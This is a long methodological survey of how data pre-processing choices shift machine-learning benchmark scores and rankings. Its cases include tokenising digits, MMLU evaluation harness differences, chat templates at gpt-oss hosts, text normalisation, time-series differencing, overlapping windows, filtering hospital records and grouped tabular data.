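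The remaining differences sometimes help. Jain and colleagues sampled several splits of the same programming problem and had the model answer each one without randomness. Some splits led to correct programs for problems the model did not solve with ordinary random sampling, but unusual splits could worsen results on easy problems. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into characters helped Llama 3.1 8B with tasks that depend on spelling, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Its accuracy at matching code to its description rose from 68.6% to 82.9%.

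These findings may differ from the results for the space before the answer letter, where a single token mattered, because the two experiments changed different parts of the input. A model can use the rest of the question to make sense of an oddly split word. The final space comes right where the test program reads the answer, so the model has no later text to help it recover. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since all three models kept more of their score when they wrote a free answer than when they had to choose an option directly.

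Random splits are also a stress test that ordinary pipelines would not use. A test designer is much more likely to change how numbers are split.

### How numbers are split

Tokenisers split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen models make every digit a token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, whereas people who write 1,000,000 group them from the right.

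The direction matters in a sum. Zheng and colleagues give the example 8492079913 + 4877278482.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, the last groups are 913 and 482. They add up to 1,395, so the last group of the sum is 395, with a carry of 1. The other groups work the same way. When the digits are grouped from the left, the first groups add up to 1,336, but the first group of the sum is 133. The sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, which shifts every group.

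Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Accuracy was 36.5% with the digits in their normal groups and 70.2% when the researchers regrouped them from the right. The model and the text of the questions were the same in both runs.

Larger models show traces of the same problem. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of random numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left, was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. At those lengths, grouping from the left or the right produces the same groups.

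Many of the wrong answers matched the result of shifting one of the numbers sideways before adding. The most common shift was three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of digits in each model's tokens.

Tokenisation explains only part of the difficulty. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were carrying errors in columns that added up to exactly 9 or 10. These errors seemed random, with about the same chance of occurring in each such column. Models that read one digit at a time also became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it then usually wrote a short program to add the numbers.

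The scoring rule in this experiment was also a pre-processing choice. Bie and colleagues deleted commas from the replies before looking for the answer, so "1,234" counted as correct but "1 234" did not.

An evaluator can add commas to the numbers in a question to regroup the digits without changing the tokeniser. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested this and other number formats. Some models did as well with commas as with plain digits, or better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did badly on formatted numbers. Its single-digit tokens can't fully explain this, so a format that helps one model may hurt another for reasons that have little to do with tokens. No single number format is neutral between models, so a test that uses only one can favour the models that handle it well.

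Developers of new models have started to act on such findings. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the right. The first version of the rule sometimes took minutes to process a document with a very long run of digits, so the team replaced it with a three-stage procedure that caps each run at 510 characters.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

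Outside controlled experiments, several things usually change at once. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the paper that introduced the models. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's test program, while Meta's researchers had adapted the original program from the team that created MMLU.

Hugging Face ran both programs, plus HELM, on the same eight models. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, shown here as percentages.

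| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came first with EleutherAI's program and third with the other two. EleutherAI's program also brought the models' scores closer together, lowering those of the strong models by up to 15 points and raising those of the weakest by 7 to 10.

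The prompts differed slightly. The original program's prompt opened with a line naming the subject of the questions. HELM kept this line and put "Question:" before each question, while EleutherAI's program dropped the line and added "Choices:" before the options.

The programs also determined the model's answers differently. The original compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM had the model write a letter, and EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and text. Scores from the original and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, even though their prompts were not identical, so comparing complete answers probably affected scores more than the prompt wording did. Hugging Face did not test these effects separately.

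Comparing complete answers makes a score depend on the length of the options, since every extra token lowers the total log-probability. One remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, but EleutherAI warns that the result then depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models both give option A a total log-probability of −6 and option B a total of −5. If the first model's tokeniser splits each option into two tokens, the averages are −3 and −2.5, and the program picks B. If the second model's tokeniser splits A into three tokens and B into two, the averages are −2 and −2.5, and the program picks A. One model is therefore marked wrong, even though its total log-probabilities are the same as the other model's.

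In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed a different fault, reporting that the old version of EleutherAI's program handled tokens in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA models and that a newer version would raise their scores by about 5 points on average. Another user traced this to how the program encoded the prompt and the answer that followed it. With the newer version, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7%. But the developers had also changed the program to make it more like the original, so this recovery doesn't show how much of the gap came from token handling.

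The person who had run MMLU for the LLaMA paper joined another thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, and posted the prompt format. He also named two other sources of variation, one in data preparation and one numerical. The program cut the beginning off prompts that were too long for the model, so the score depended on the length limit. Repeated runs could also differ slightly, perhaps because of the order in which the graphics processors did their calculations.

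One participant in that thread argued that the absolute scores hardly mattered because every model on the leaderboard received the same prompt. Another agreed, but added that if the format did matter, "that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". Hugging Face's table shows that the format did matter, since the models ranked differently depending on the program used.

Hugging Face adopted the corrected program and updated the leaderboard, but its scores were still hard to reproduce exactly. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user ran LLaMA 7B on MMLU with the code version Hugging Face had named and got 35.6%, while the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. The user suspected that the leaderboard's code had changed since then.

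### One model at different hosts

A model with public weights can also score differently depending on which company runs it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and many companies soon offered it as an online service. These hosts start from the same weights, but each one has to convert a user's messages into the model's input format. A chat template does this by adding markers that show who is speaking and where each message ends. OpenAI trained the model on a format called Harmony, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A host that gets this format wrong gives the model different input for the same question.

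The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested the hosts soon after the release. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted the results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the hosts differed most. According to ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon's service, Bedrock, was 6.3 percentage points behind the best host on GPQA Diamond, 10% behind on AIME 2025 and 4.9% behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Google's service, Vertex AI, was also 10% behind on AIME. A different host came first on each test.

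Random sampling can't account for gaps this large. Artificial Analysis ran the 30 AIME questions 32 times at each host, which gives 960 answers and a standard error from sampling of at most 1.6 points. Comparing a host with the best of many exaggerates its deficit a little, but not by 10%.

Repeated runs don't show which of the other possible causes was responsible. A host may use the wrong template, which is a fault in data preparation. It may store the weights or calculate at lower numerical precision, which leaves the input unchanged. It may also apply different sampling settings or ignore a user's request for longer reasoning. Numerical differences alone could be large enough to explain the difference in scores, since Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's score vary by up to 8% between computing clusters.

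According to Liang (2025) in *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation*, Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that correctness could vary somewhat between hosts. ndurner adds that the reported accuracies later improved. The weights were public from the start, so the improvement suggests that some of the earlier errors came from how the hosts ran the model, but it doesn't show whether they had corrected the template, the precision or a setting.

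In 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b and published an index of their accuracy. Such an index helps customers choose a host, but to find out whether the template causes the differences in accuracy, an investigator would have to send exactly the same tokens to every host and see whether they remain. This is difficult when a host accepts only messages and applies the template itself.

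## Models retrained on differently prepared data

Testing a trained model on altered questions shows how well it handles input unlike its training data. But developers normally prepare training and test data in the same way, so a model can adapt to the pipeline as it learns. To measure a pipeline's effect on the whole system, an experimenter has to retrain the model with each pipeline and then test it. With 16 pipelines, four models and three runs of each combination, this takes 192 training runs.

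Models need to be trained more than once with each pipeline because training is partly random. A difference in accuracy between two pipelines means little unless it is clearly larger than the difference between two runs of the same pipeline.

### Lowercasing, lemmas and stems

Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2017), in *On the Role of Text Preprocessing in Neural Network Architectures*, trained two neural text classifiers on nine datasets, some for classifying texts by topic and others for classifying reviews as positive or negative. One classifier was a convolutional network, which detects informative short sequences of words. The other added a recurrent layer (an LSTM), which processes the features in order.

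One study compared plain tokenised text with three alternatives: lowercased text, lemmatised text (in which "is asking" becomes "be ask"), and text with word groups such as "United States" joined into single tokens. Each score is the average of two runs. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy of the model with the recurrent layer.

| Dataset | Documents | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
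| BBC news | 2,225 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,846 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 1.1 |
| Reuters news | 9,178 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 0.5 |
| Ohsumed (medical) | 23,166 | 29.0 | 37.5 | 8.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes snippets | 438,000 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 0.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50,000 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 1.2 |
| PL05 film snippets | 10,662 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 0.8 |
| PL04 film reviews | 2,000 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 6.3 |
| Stanford film phrases | 119,783 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 0.5 |

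Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar report an average gap of 2.4 points, but Ohsumed and PL04 account for most of it. The median gap of 1.1 points is more typical.

On Ohsumed, preprocessing also changed which model scored higher. The simpler model scored 35.3% on plain tokenised text, against 30.8% for the model with the recurrent layer. On lowercased text, the recurrent model led by 37.5% to 36.0%. Medical texts contain many rare terms, and the researchers had trained their word vectors (the numbers that represent words in the network) on general web text. Lowercasing and lemmatising merge rare forms of a word, which gives the model more examples of each word.

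The researchers suggest that preparation matters less when there is plenty of training data. The table only partly supports this. The two largest datasets have small gaps, but so does Reuters, which has fewer than 10,000 documents. Ohsumed has the largest gap, even though it is larger than five of the other datasets.

A second experiment kept the datasets as plain tokenised text and changed only the text used to train the word vectors. On 20 Newsgroups, training the vectors on lowercased text cut the simpler model's accuracy from 89.2% to 84.6%, although lowercasing both the vectors' training text and the dataset had given 89.8%. With the same mismatch, the accuracy of the model with the recurrent layer rose from 90.7% to 91.8%. The mismatch seems to have hurt the simpler model because capitalised names in the dataset have no vectors if the vectors were trained only on lowercase text, but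 this can't be the full explanation, since the other model improved.

Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, conclude that pre-processing still affects the accuracy of later pre-trained models, even though these models start with most of their knowledge of language. They tested nine classifiers, including the pre-trained models RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, with lowercasing, removal of very common words ("stop words"), and stemming, which cuts words down to their stems. Applying these steps in every combination and order gave 16 versions of each text. Their best-known result is a difference in accuracy of more than 25% for XLNet on the IMDB film reviews.

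XLNet scored 88.6% when only the stop words were removed, but 24.1 points lower, at 64.5%, when the text was stemmed, lowercased and then stripped of stop words. The other five orders of the same three steps gave between 78.2% and 83.7%. Lowercasing before stemming, rather than after, raised the score by 13.7 points, even though this swap should barely change the text.

The most likely reason is unstable training. Each score is the median of five runs, and one of the runs behind the 64.5% was 18 points away from it. Some other combinations had a run that fell 32 to 34 points below the median, to about 50%. Guessing would give the same accuracy on this test, so the model had apparently learned nothing in those runs.

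The typical effects are much smaller. Across the versions of the IMDB reviews without stemming, the accuracy of RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA each varied by only about 1 point. Stemming alone lowered each model's accuracy by about 3 points. It had almost no effect on a convolutional network that Siino and colleagues trained from scratch, whose accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% under all 16 pipelines. They attribute the difference to pre-training. This makes sense, because ordinary English rarely has stems such as "differ" where "different" belongs, so pre-training includes few examples of them, while a model trained from scratch learns the stems as its vocabulary.

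They also report that a simple classifier beat the best pre-trained model by 2 points at identifying authors who spread fake news. The test set had only 200 authors, so the lead amounts to four authors. They also used test-set accuracy to decide when to stop training the neural models, which tends to raise those models' scores. On 20 Newsgroups, they report accuracies between 2% and 16% for three simple classifiers. Guessing among the 20 categories would give 5%, so these results are weak evidence about pre-processing.

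### Splitting names in program code

Code summarisation means writing a short description of a piece of code. Programmers often run words together in names, as in "getFixQuality". If a model treats each such name as one token, the test data will contain many names that were not in the training data.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, tested four operations on Java code: splitting names into their parts, lowercasing, removing punctuation, and replacing strings and numbers with generic markers. They trained four models under all 16 combinations of these operations, three times each, on 69,708 methods (short units of code) paired with descriptions. The table shows the range of each model's BLEU score over the 16 combinations.

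| Model | Main feature | Lowest BLEU | Highest BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rencos | Looks up similar code in the training data | 20.21 | 24.21 |
| NCS | Uses the Transformer design | 11.12 | 13.67 |
| CodeNN | Reads the code as a sequence of tokens | 6.98 | 7.54 |
| Astattgru | Also reads the code's grammatical structure | 5.30 | 6.67 |

Shi and colleagues summarise the effect as −18% to +25%, but the two figures have different baselines. The −18% is the drop in NCS's score from its best pipeline to using none of the operations, a difference of 2.45 BLEU points. The +25% is the gain in Astattgru's score from its worst pipeline to a good one, a difference of 1.32 points.

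Every model's worst score is higher than the best score of the model ranked below it, so the ranking stays the same even if each model uses a different pipeline. A comparison between two versions of NCS would be much less reliable, because changing the pipeline can raise its score by more than a new method that adds 2 BLEU points.

Only splitting names had a statistically significant effect, raising the average score from 11.34 to 12.15. CodeNN gained practically nothing from it, while NCS gained almost a point.

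Shi and colleagues also combined four copies of each model, with each copy trained under a different pipeline. This raised NCS from 13.67 to 19.90, which they take as a sign that the pipelines preserve different information. But combining models usually helps even if they were all trained on the same data, so four copies trained under one pipeline would have been a useful comparison.

Splitting names can do harm when it is applied to the human-written descriptions of code. In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Mu and colleagues (2022) examined these descriptions in four code datasets and found that 31% to 66% of the entries had faults from poor preparation. In one dataset, splitting names had turned the field name "jTextField" into "j text field". Keeping only the first line of a comment had cut "Returns the high-value for an item within a series" to "returns the high value". Models retrained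 on the cleaned data scored 21% to 27% higher on BLEU. These faults are errors rather than reasonable alternatives, but researchers had trained and compared many models on the faulty datasets.

### Differencing and scaling a time series

Data preparation has larger effects in forecasting, where it clearly changes how models rank. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) ran 11 models under 16 pipelines on 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, for a total of about 5.1 million experiments. Of the series, 24,000 are quarterly, and the rest are weekly, daily or hourly.

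The 16 pipelines come from four optional steps. Scaling subtracts a series' mean and divides by its standard deviation. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the one before:

wₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Seasonal differencing replaces each value with its change since one seasonal cycle earlier, such as the same quarter last year. The Box–Cox transformation, a generalised logarithm, shrinks large values more than small ones. After forecasting, the program reverses every step to return the forecasts to the original units.

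Differencing can remove a trend that scaling leaves in place. Suppose the training values are 100, 110, 120 and 130, and the next value is 140. Scaling turns the training values into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the next value into 2.24, which is still above every training value. Differencing uses the changes between consecutive values, so the training data become 10, 10 and 10, and the next change is also 10.

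The main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average |actual − forecast| / average |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|

The denominator is the average error, on the training data, of a forecast that repeats the value from one season (m steps) earlier. Lower scores are better. In the table, "built-in" marks the models that Galindo Padilha and colleagues class as already including some treatment for trends, seasons or changes of level. The last column uses whichever pipeline turned out best for each series.

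| Model | Built-in | No steps | Scaling | Differencing and scaling | Best single pipeline | Best for each series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETS | yes | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.34 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Theta | yes | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.60 | 2.22 | 1.41 |
| Chronos2-Synth | yes | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA | yes | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.38 |
| TimesNet | yes | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.08 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
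| PatchTST | yes | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Linear regression | no | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
| XGBoost | no | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| MLP | no | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| N-BEATS | no | 4.65 | 4.86 | 5.80 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| Informer | no | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

ETS, Theta and ARIMA are classical statistical methods, and most of the others are neural networks. Chronos2-Synth is a recent model that was pre-trained only on artificial series and forecasts new series without further training.

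When the data are only scaled, as is usual in forecasting benchmarks, the six models with built-in treatment rank highest. Informer ranks last with a MASE of 5.51, more than twice PatchTST's 2.66. When the data are both differenced and scaled, Informer improves to 2.25 and PatchTST worsens to 3.04. Both models use the Transformer design, so a benchmark that only scaled the data would make PatchTST's version look far better than Informer's.

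Galindo Padilha and colleagues call this "structural preprocessing bias". They mean that some models include their own pre-processing while others depend on the benchmark to supply it, so a ranking partly reflects which steps each model had. For example, PatchTST includes RevIN, which standardises each stretch of input by its own mean and spread and restores them in the forecast, while Informer has no comparable step.

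The pattern of results fits this account, except that differencing helped ARIMA and Chronos2-Synth, which both have built-in treatment, and hurt N-BEATS, which has none. Built-in treatment is part of what a user gets from a model, so a benchmark that gives higher scores to models with it isn't necessarily unfair. But the benchmark can't show that the higher scores come from the rest of the model's design.

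Differencing can also make forecasts less accurate, because the program has to add up the predicted changes to get back to the original values, and small errors accumulate. If a model overestimates every quarterly change by 0.5, its forecast for the eighth quarter is 4 too high. Using both kinds of differencing on a series with no seasonal pattern mostly amplifies noise, and reversing the Box–Cox transformation can then magnify the errors enormously. With all three steps, linear regression had an average MASE of about 10³⁷, though a few extreme forecasts can dominate an average like this.

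The reversal between Informer and PatchTST also appears with a percentage error that has an upper limit, so it does not depend on such extremes. PatchTST leads by 10.4% to 16.0% with scaling alone, and Informer leads by 10.6% to 14.5% with both scaling and differencing.

The change of ranking is less robust to how the neural networks were trained. In the main experiment, the researchers trained each network on many series together. When they trained a separate model for each series, Informer (3.03) and PatchTST (3.08) were nearly level after differencing and scaling, and PatchTST (2.27) still led Informer (4.95) after scaling alone. Galindo Padilha and colleagues consider the two sets of results essentially the same. That is true of the general finding that models without built-in treatment are more sensitive, but not of this change of ranking.

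The researchers also fixed the model settings, taking them from an earlier benchmark so that only the pre-processing varied. They warn against reading the results as a ranking of well-tuned models. For quarterly series, the networks received only the last four values as input. PatchTST, which was designed for long-term forecasting, might respond quite differently to differencing with a longer input.

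### Choosing the pipeline in hindsight

According to the benchmark, choosing the pipeline for each series improves the models by between 27% (ETS) and 87% (Informer).

Galindo Padilha and colleagues got these figures by comparing the forecast errors of all 16 pipelines on each series and keeping the lowest. A forecaster can't do this, because the values needed to calculate the errors aren't known yet. A quarterly series has only eight values to forecast, so luck can easily decide which pipeline comes out best. The lowest of the 16 errors would look like an improvement even if all the pipelines were equally good.

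The gains are larger still when measured against no pre-processing, but few people would give a neural network like Informer raw values, and its MASE of 106.75 without pre-processing is very easy to beat. Using a single pipeline for all the series gains much less for most models. Compared with no pre-processing, the best single pipeline lowers average MASE by 0% for Theta, 3% for ETS, 6% for ARIMA, 10% for PatchTST and about 21% for linear regression and XGBoost. Only N-BEATS, the MLP and Informer gain more. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best single pipeline by its test scores, but luck has much less effect on an average over 29,000 series.

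Choosing in hindsight also favours models whose errors vary widely between pipelines, because the lowest of their 16 errors tends to be lower. N-BEATS has the worst score when each model uses its best single pipeline, but ties for first place when the pipeline is chosen separately for each series. Some of that jump may come from a real match between pipelines and series. In the benchmark, several models without built-in treatment did best with differencing on series with a strong trend and with other steps on series without one. A forecaster could use such a rule in advance. The 27% to 87% range combines such gains with luck, so it should be read as an upper limit.

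Preprocessing can still affect measured accuracy when researchers choose the pipeline without looking at the test set, as a study of chemical data shows. In *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data*, Reiter, Cornet and colleagues (2026) used 66 datasets of near-infrared spectra, which record how a sample such as grain or soil interacts with light at hundreds of wavelengths. Chemists usually correct spectra for scattered light, a drifting baseline and noise before predicting a property such as protein content.

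The model of most interest was TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025. Its developers pre-trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. It takes a new dataset's training examples as input and makes predictions without retraining. For each dataset, Reiter and colleagues chose the corrections by cross-validation on the training portion, then used the test portion once.

On the 54 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, TabPFN, a recent pre-trained model, had the best average rank when chosen corrections were applied to the spectra, and it did significantly better than on raw spectra. On the 12 classification datasets, TabPFN on raw spectra had the best average rank, with the corrected version close behind.

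### Windows cut from recordings

Researchers who classify recordings, such as motion-sensor data from a person walking or sitting, or EEG recordings of brain activity, usually cut them into windows and treat each window as a separate example. The length of the windows and the amount they overlap can both change the measured accuracy.

Window length changes the test itself. Suppose a person walks for 33 seconds and then sits for 27. With five-second windows that don't overlap, one window in 12 contains both activities. The share rises to one in six with ten-second windows and one in three with twenty-second windows. If the researcher labels each window by the activity that fills most of it, the five-second window from 30 to 35 counts as walking, but the ten-second window from 30 to 40 counts as sitting, so the two seconds after the change get different labels. If the researcher discards mixed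 windows instead, the test loses the moments that are probably hardest to classify, and longer windows remove more of them.

Longer windows also give the model more information about each item, so accuracy can rise because the evidence is better, because the set of items is easier, or both. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Overlap creates a different problem if the researcher cuts the windows first and then assigns them at random to training and test data. Take five-second windows that each overlap the next by half, with 80% of them going into the training data. Apart from the windows at the ends of the recording, each test window shares its first half with one neighbour and its second half with another. The chance that at least one of these neighbours is in the training data is

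1 − 0.2² = 0.96

If windows overlap by half and a random 80% of them are used for training, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are in the training data is 0.8² = 0.64. In that case, the training data contain every measurement in the test window, usually with the same label. If the windows overlap by three quarters, each moment falls into four windows, and the training data contain on average 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the measurements in a test window. A model can score well on such a test by recognising pieces of recordings, which won't help it with a new person.

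Overlapping the test windows by half also nearly doubles their number without adding any new data. Treating the windows as independent would therefore make the margin of error too narrow.

The size of the resulting error depends on the data. Program code also contains many copies. In one code dataset, Shi and colleagues removed the test methods that also appeared in the training data, which cut the test set from 8,714 methods to 6,449. On one version of BLEU, CodeNN fell from 26.0 to 8.9 and Astattgru from 27.1 to 7.5, which reversed their ranking. Rencos, which looks up similar code, fell from 41.0 to 23.0.

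Similarity between training and test items can also raise scores, even without exact duplicates. Another dataset in the same work had no exact duplicates, but methods from the same software project tend to resemble each other. When Shi and colleagues split the methods at random, NCS scored 25.17 and Rencos 19.56. When they kept each project entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the scores were 6.66 and 6.65. NCS's lead shrank from 5.61 points to 0.01, though they describe the ranking as basically unchanged.

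Windows from the same person resemble each other even when they don't overlap, because people have their own ways of walking and patterns of brain activity. Assigning whole recordings to the training or test set before cutting them into windows prevents the sets from sharing measurements. Assigning all of a person's recordings to one set also removes this resemblance between the sets, and is the right test if the system has to work for new people.

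### Which patients stay in the data

Researchers who work with hospital records often remove patients with too many missing measurements. This can change the prediction problem, even though it looks like cleaning.

Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested 11 filters, mainly on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They used seven vital signs from the first 24 hours after admission to predict whether a patient would spend more than three days in intensive care and whether they would die in hospital. For each filter, they retrained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

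Some filters remove only impossible values. The highest heart rate in the data was 9,999,999 beats per minute. Keeping only heart rates between 1 and 600 removed 507 of about 1.16 million records, lowered the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4, and left the median at 86. This step is hard to object to, even if a model scores lower afterwards.

Three other filters remove whole patients. The first removes anyone missing one vital sign for at least ten consecutive hours, the second anyone with no measurements for two consecutive hours, and the third anyone with at least 10% of all values missing or zero. But gaps in a record often have a medical reason, such as surgery, a scan or a move between wards, and these events are more common among the seriously ill. The remaining data describe patients whom staff could monitor without interruption.

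Filtering out patients can raise a model's score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died, and a filter removes 300 patients, including 60 who died. Deaths now make up 40 of 700 cases, or 5.7%. The accuracy of a useless model that predicts survival for everybody rises from 90% to 94.3%.

Subedar and colleagues found that the filter for missing values moved the average vital signs of patients who died and patients who survived in opposite directions. Accuracy on predicting death rose slightly, and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, rose noticeably. They think the filter made the task artificially easier. But elsewhere they say that all three filters that remove patients harm the prediction of death, which does not fit these higher scores.

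The paper also leaves unclear which patients were in the test set. It reports scoring every version on the same patients, but a filter that deletes patients from the dataset would change the test set too. If the deleted patients stayed in the test set, the filter affected only what the model learned. If they were removed, part of the change in score comes from testing on easier cases.

The researchers propose treating a McNemar test p-value below 0.0001 as a warning that a filter has changed the task. This seems too simple. With about 46,000 hospital admissions, even a small change in a model's predictions can be highly significant, and a filter could exclude an important group of patients without changing the predictions for the others. Counting the excluded patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the remaining patients would show more directly whether the filter changed the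 task.

### Group numbers in a table

Tables often contain rows that belong together, such as patients from one hospital or purchases by one customer. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, some of which have such groups. The benchmark keeps all rows from a group on the same side of the train-test split, so the test measures how well a model handles new hospitals or customers.

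A model that sees hospital numbers can learn that patients in hospital 7 tend to stay longer, but this doesn't help when every hospital in the test is new. BeyondArena therefore deletes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital number, when each row in the dataset has its own answer. When all the rows in a group share one answer, it replaces the column with 50 numbers that summarise the group.

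The benchmark's developers then repeated the comparison with the original column left in. They measured how well the two rankings of models agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical. For datasets with one answer per group, it was 0.81, which means that about one pair of models in ten changed order. For datasets with one answer per row, it was 0.43, so a single column changed the order of more than a quarter of the pairs.

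Deleting or replacing the column was better for most models but again put one at a disadvantage. TabPFN-2.6, a newer version of the model in the tests on spectra, improved substantially with the original column, and the developers conclude that their standard results understate its performance on grouped data.

Changing how the benchmark converted text into numbers had much less effect on the ranking. Replacing a large language model's encoding with a classical word-count method gave a tau of 1.00 for short texts and 0.89 for long ones. On long texts, nearly all the models predicted better with the classical method, so scores can change considerably while the ranking changes little.

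### When a ranking changes

A preprocessing step reverses the ranking of two models only if it shifts the gap between them by more than the gap's original size. Adding differencing to scaling lowered Informer's MASE by 3.26 and raised PatchTST's by 0.38, a combined shift of 3.64, which was enough to reverse the original gap of 2.85. On the medical texts, lowercasing added 6.7 points to one classifier and 0.7 to the other, and this shift of 6.0 reversed a gap of 4.5. The four operations on Java code also affected the models differently, but the gaps between the models were too large for the ranking to change.

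Preprocessing affects accuracy most in models that can't compensate for an unsuitable form of the data. Informer has no other way to handle a trend, and XLNet has to process stems that were rare in its pre-training data. The small differences between pipelines on ordinary news and reviews suggest that most text classifiers can learn to handle either capitals or lower case if the training and test data match.

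Small effects are also the hardest to tell from random variation between runs. CodeNN's scores under the 16 pipelines span 0.56 BLEU points, but most of that spread could be noise. In another experiment by Shi and colleagues, on the same dataset before they removed the duplicates, the standard deviation between CodeNN's runs was 0.19. An average of three such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and 16 averages that differ only by chance would span about 0.39 points. Rencos varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.12 in the same experiments, so its range of 4 points must be mostly an effect of pre-processing.

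The 2017 experiments used two runs per score, which is enough to detect a gap of 8 points but too few to confirm one of half a point. The forecasting benchmark reports how much errors vary across series, but not across repeated training runs. With differencing and scaling, XGBoost, ARIMA, the MLP, Informer and linear regression all have a MASE between 2.16 and 2.27, so retraining could well change how the neural networks among them rank.

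## How often papers leave these choices out, and why they should report them

Readers can allow for these effects only if papers explain how the researchers prepared the data. Several surveys provide evidence of how often papers do this, though many of them measure something easier to check, such as whether the researchers released their code.

### Surveys that look at data preparation

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that each compared at least two translation systems. They checked whether each paper compared its scores with ones copied from earlier papers and, if so, whether all the systems had used exactly the same prepared data for training, development and testing.

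Papers rarely copied scores before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% did, and 38.5% compared systems that had used different data. Marie and colleagues checked the data only in papers that copied scores, so almost every paper that copied a score in those years seems to have had this problem. They call the 38.5% a lower bound because they left out doubtful cases. The figure also includes teams that described their data properly but used different data, so it doesn't measure how many papers failed to describe their pre-processing.

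Of the 218 papers from those two years, 38 (17.4%) had every weakness the survey looked for. They relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores, didn't use SacreBLEU (a standard scoring program that Post released), ran no significance tests, and compared systems on different data.

*Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a review of 164 studies, comes closer to counting missing details. Only 44 of the studies (27%) gave enough detail to be repeated. Repeating another 52 (32%) would require guessing some steps, typically the pre-processing. The other 68 (41%) left out something more basic, such as which algorithm they used or how people had labelled the data. Some of those probably left out pre-processing details too, so the share of studies that did so is likely to be higher than 32%.

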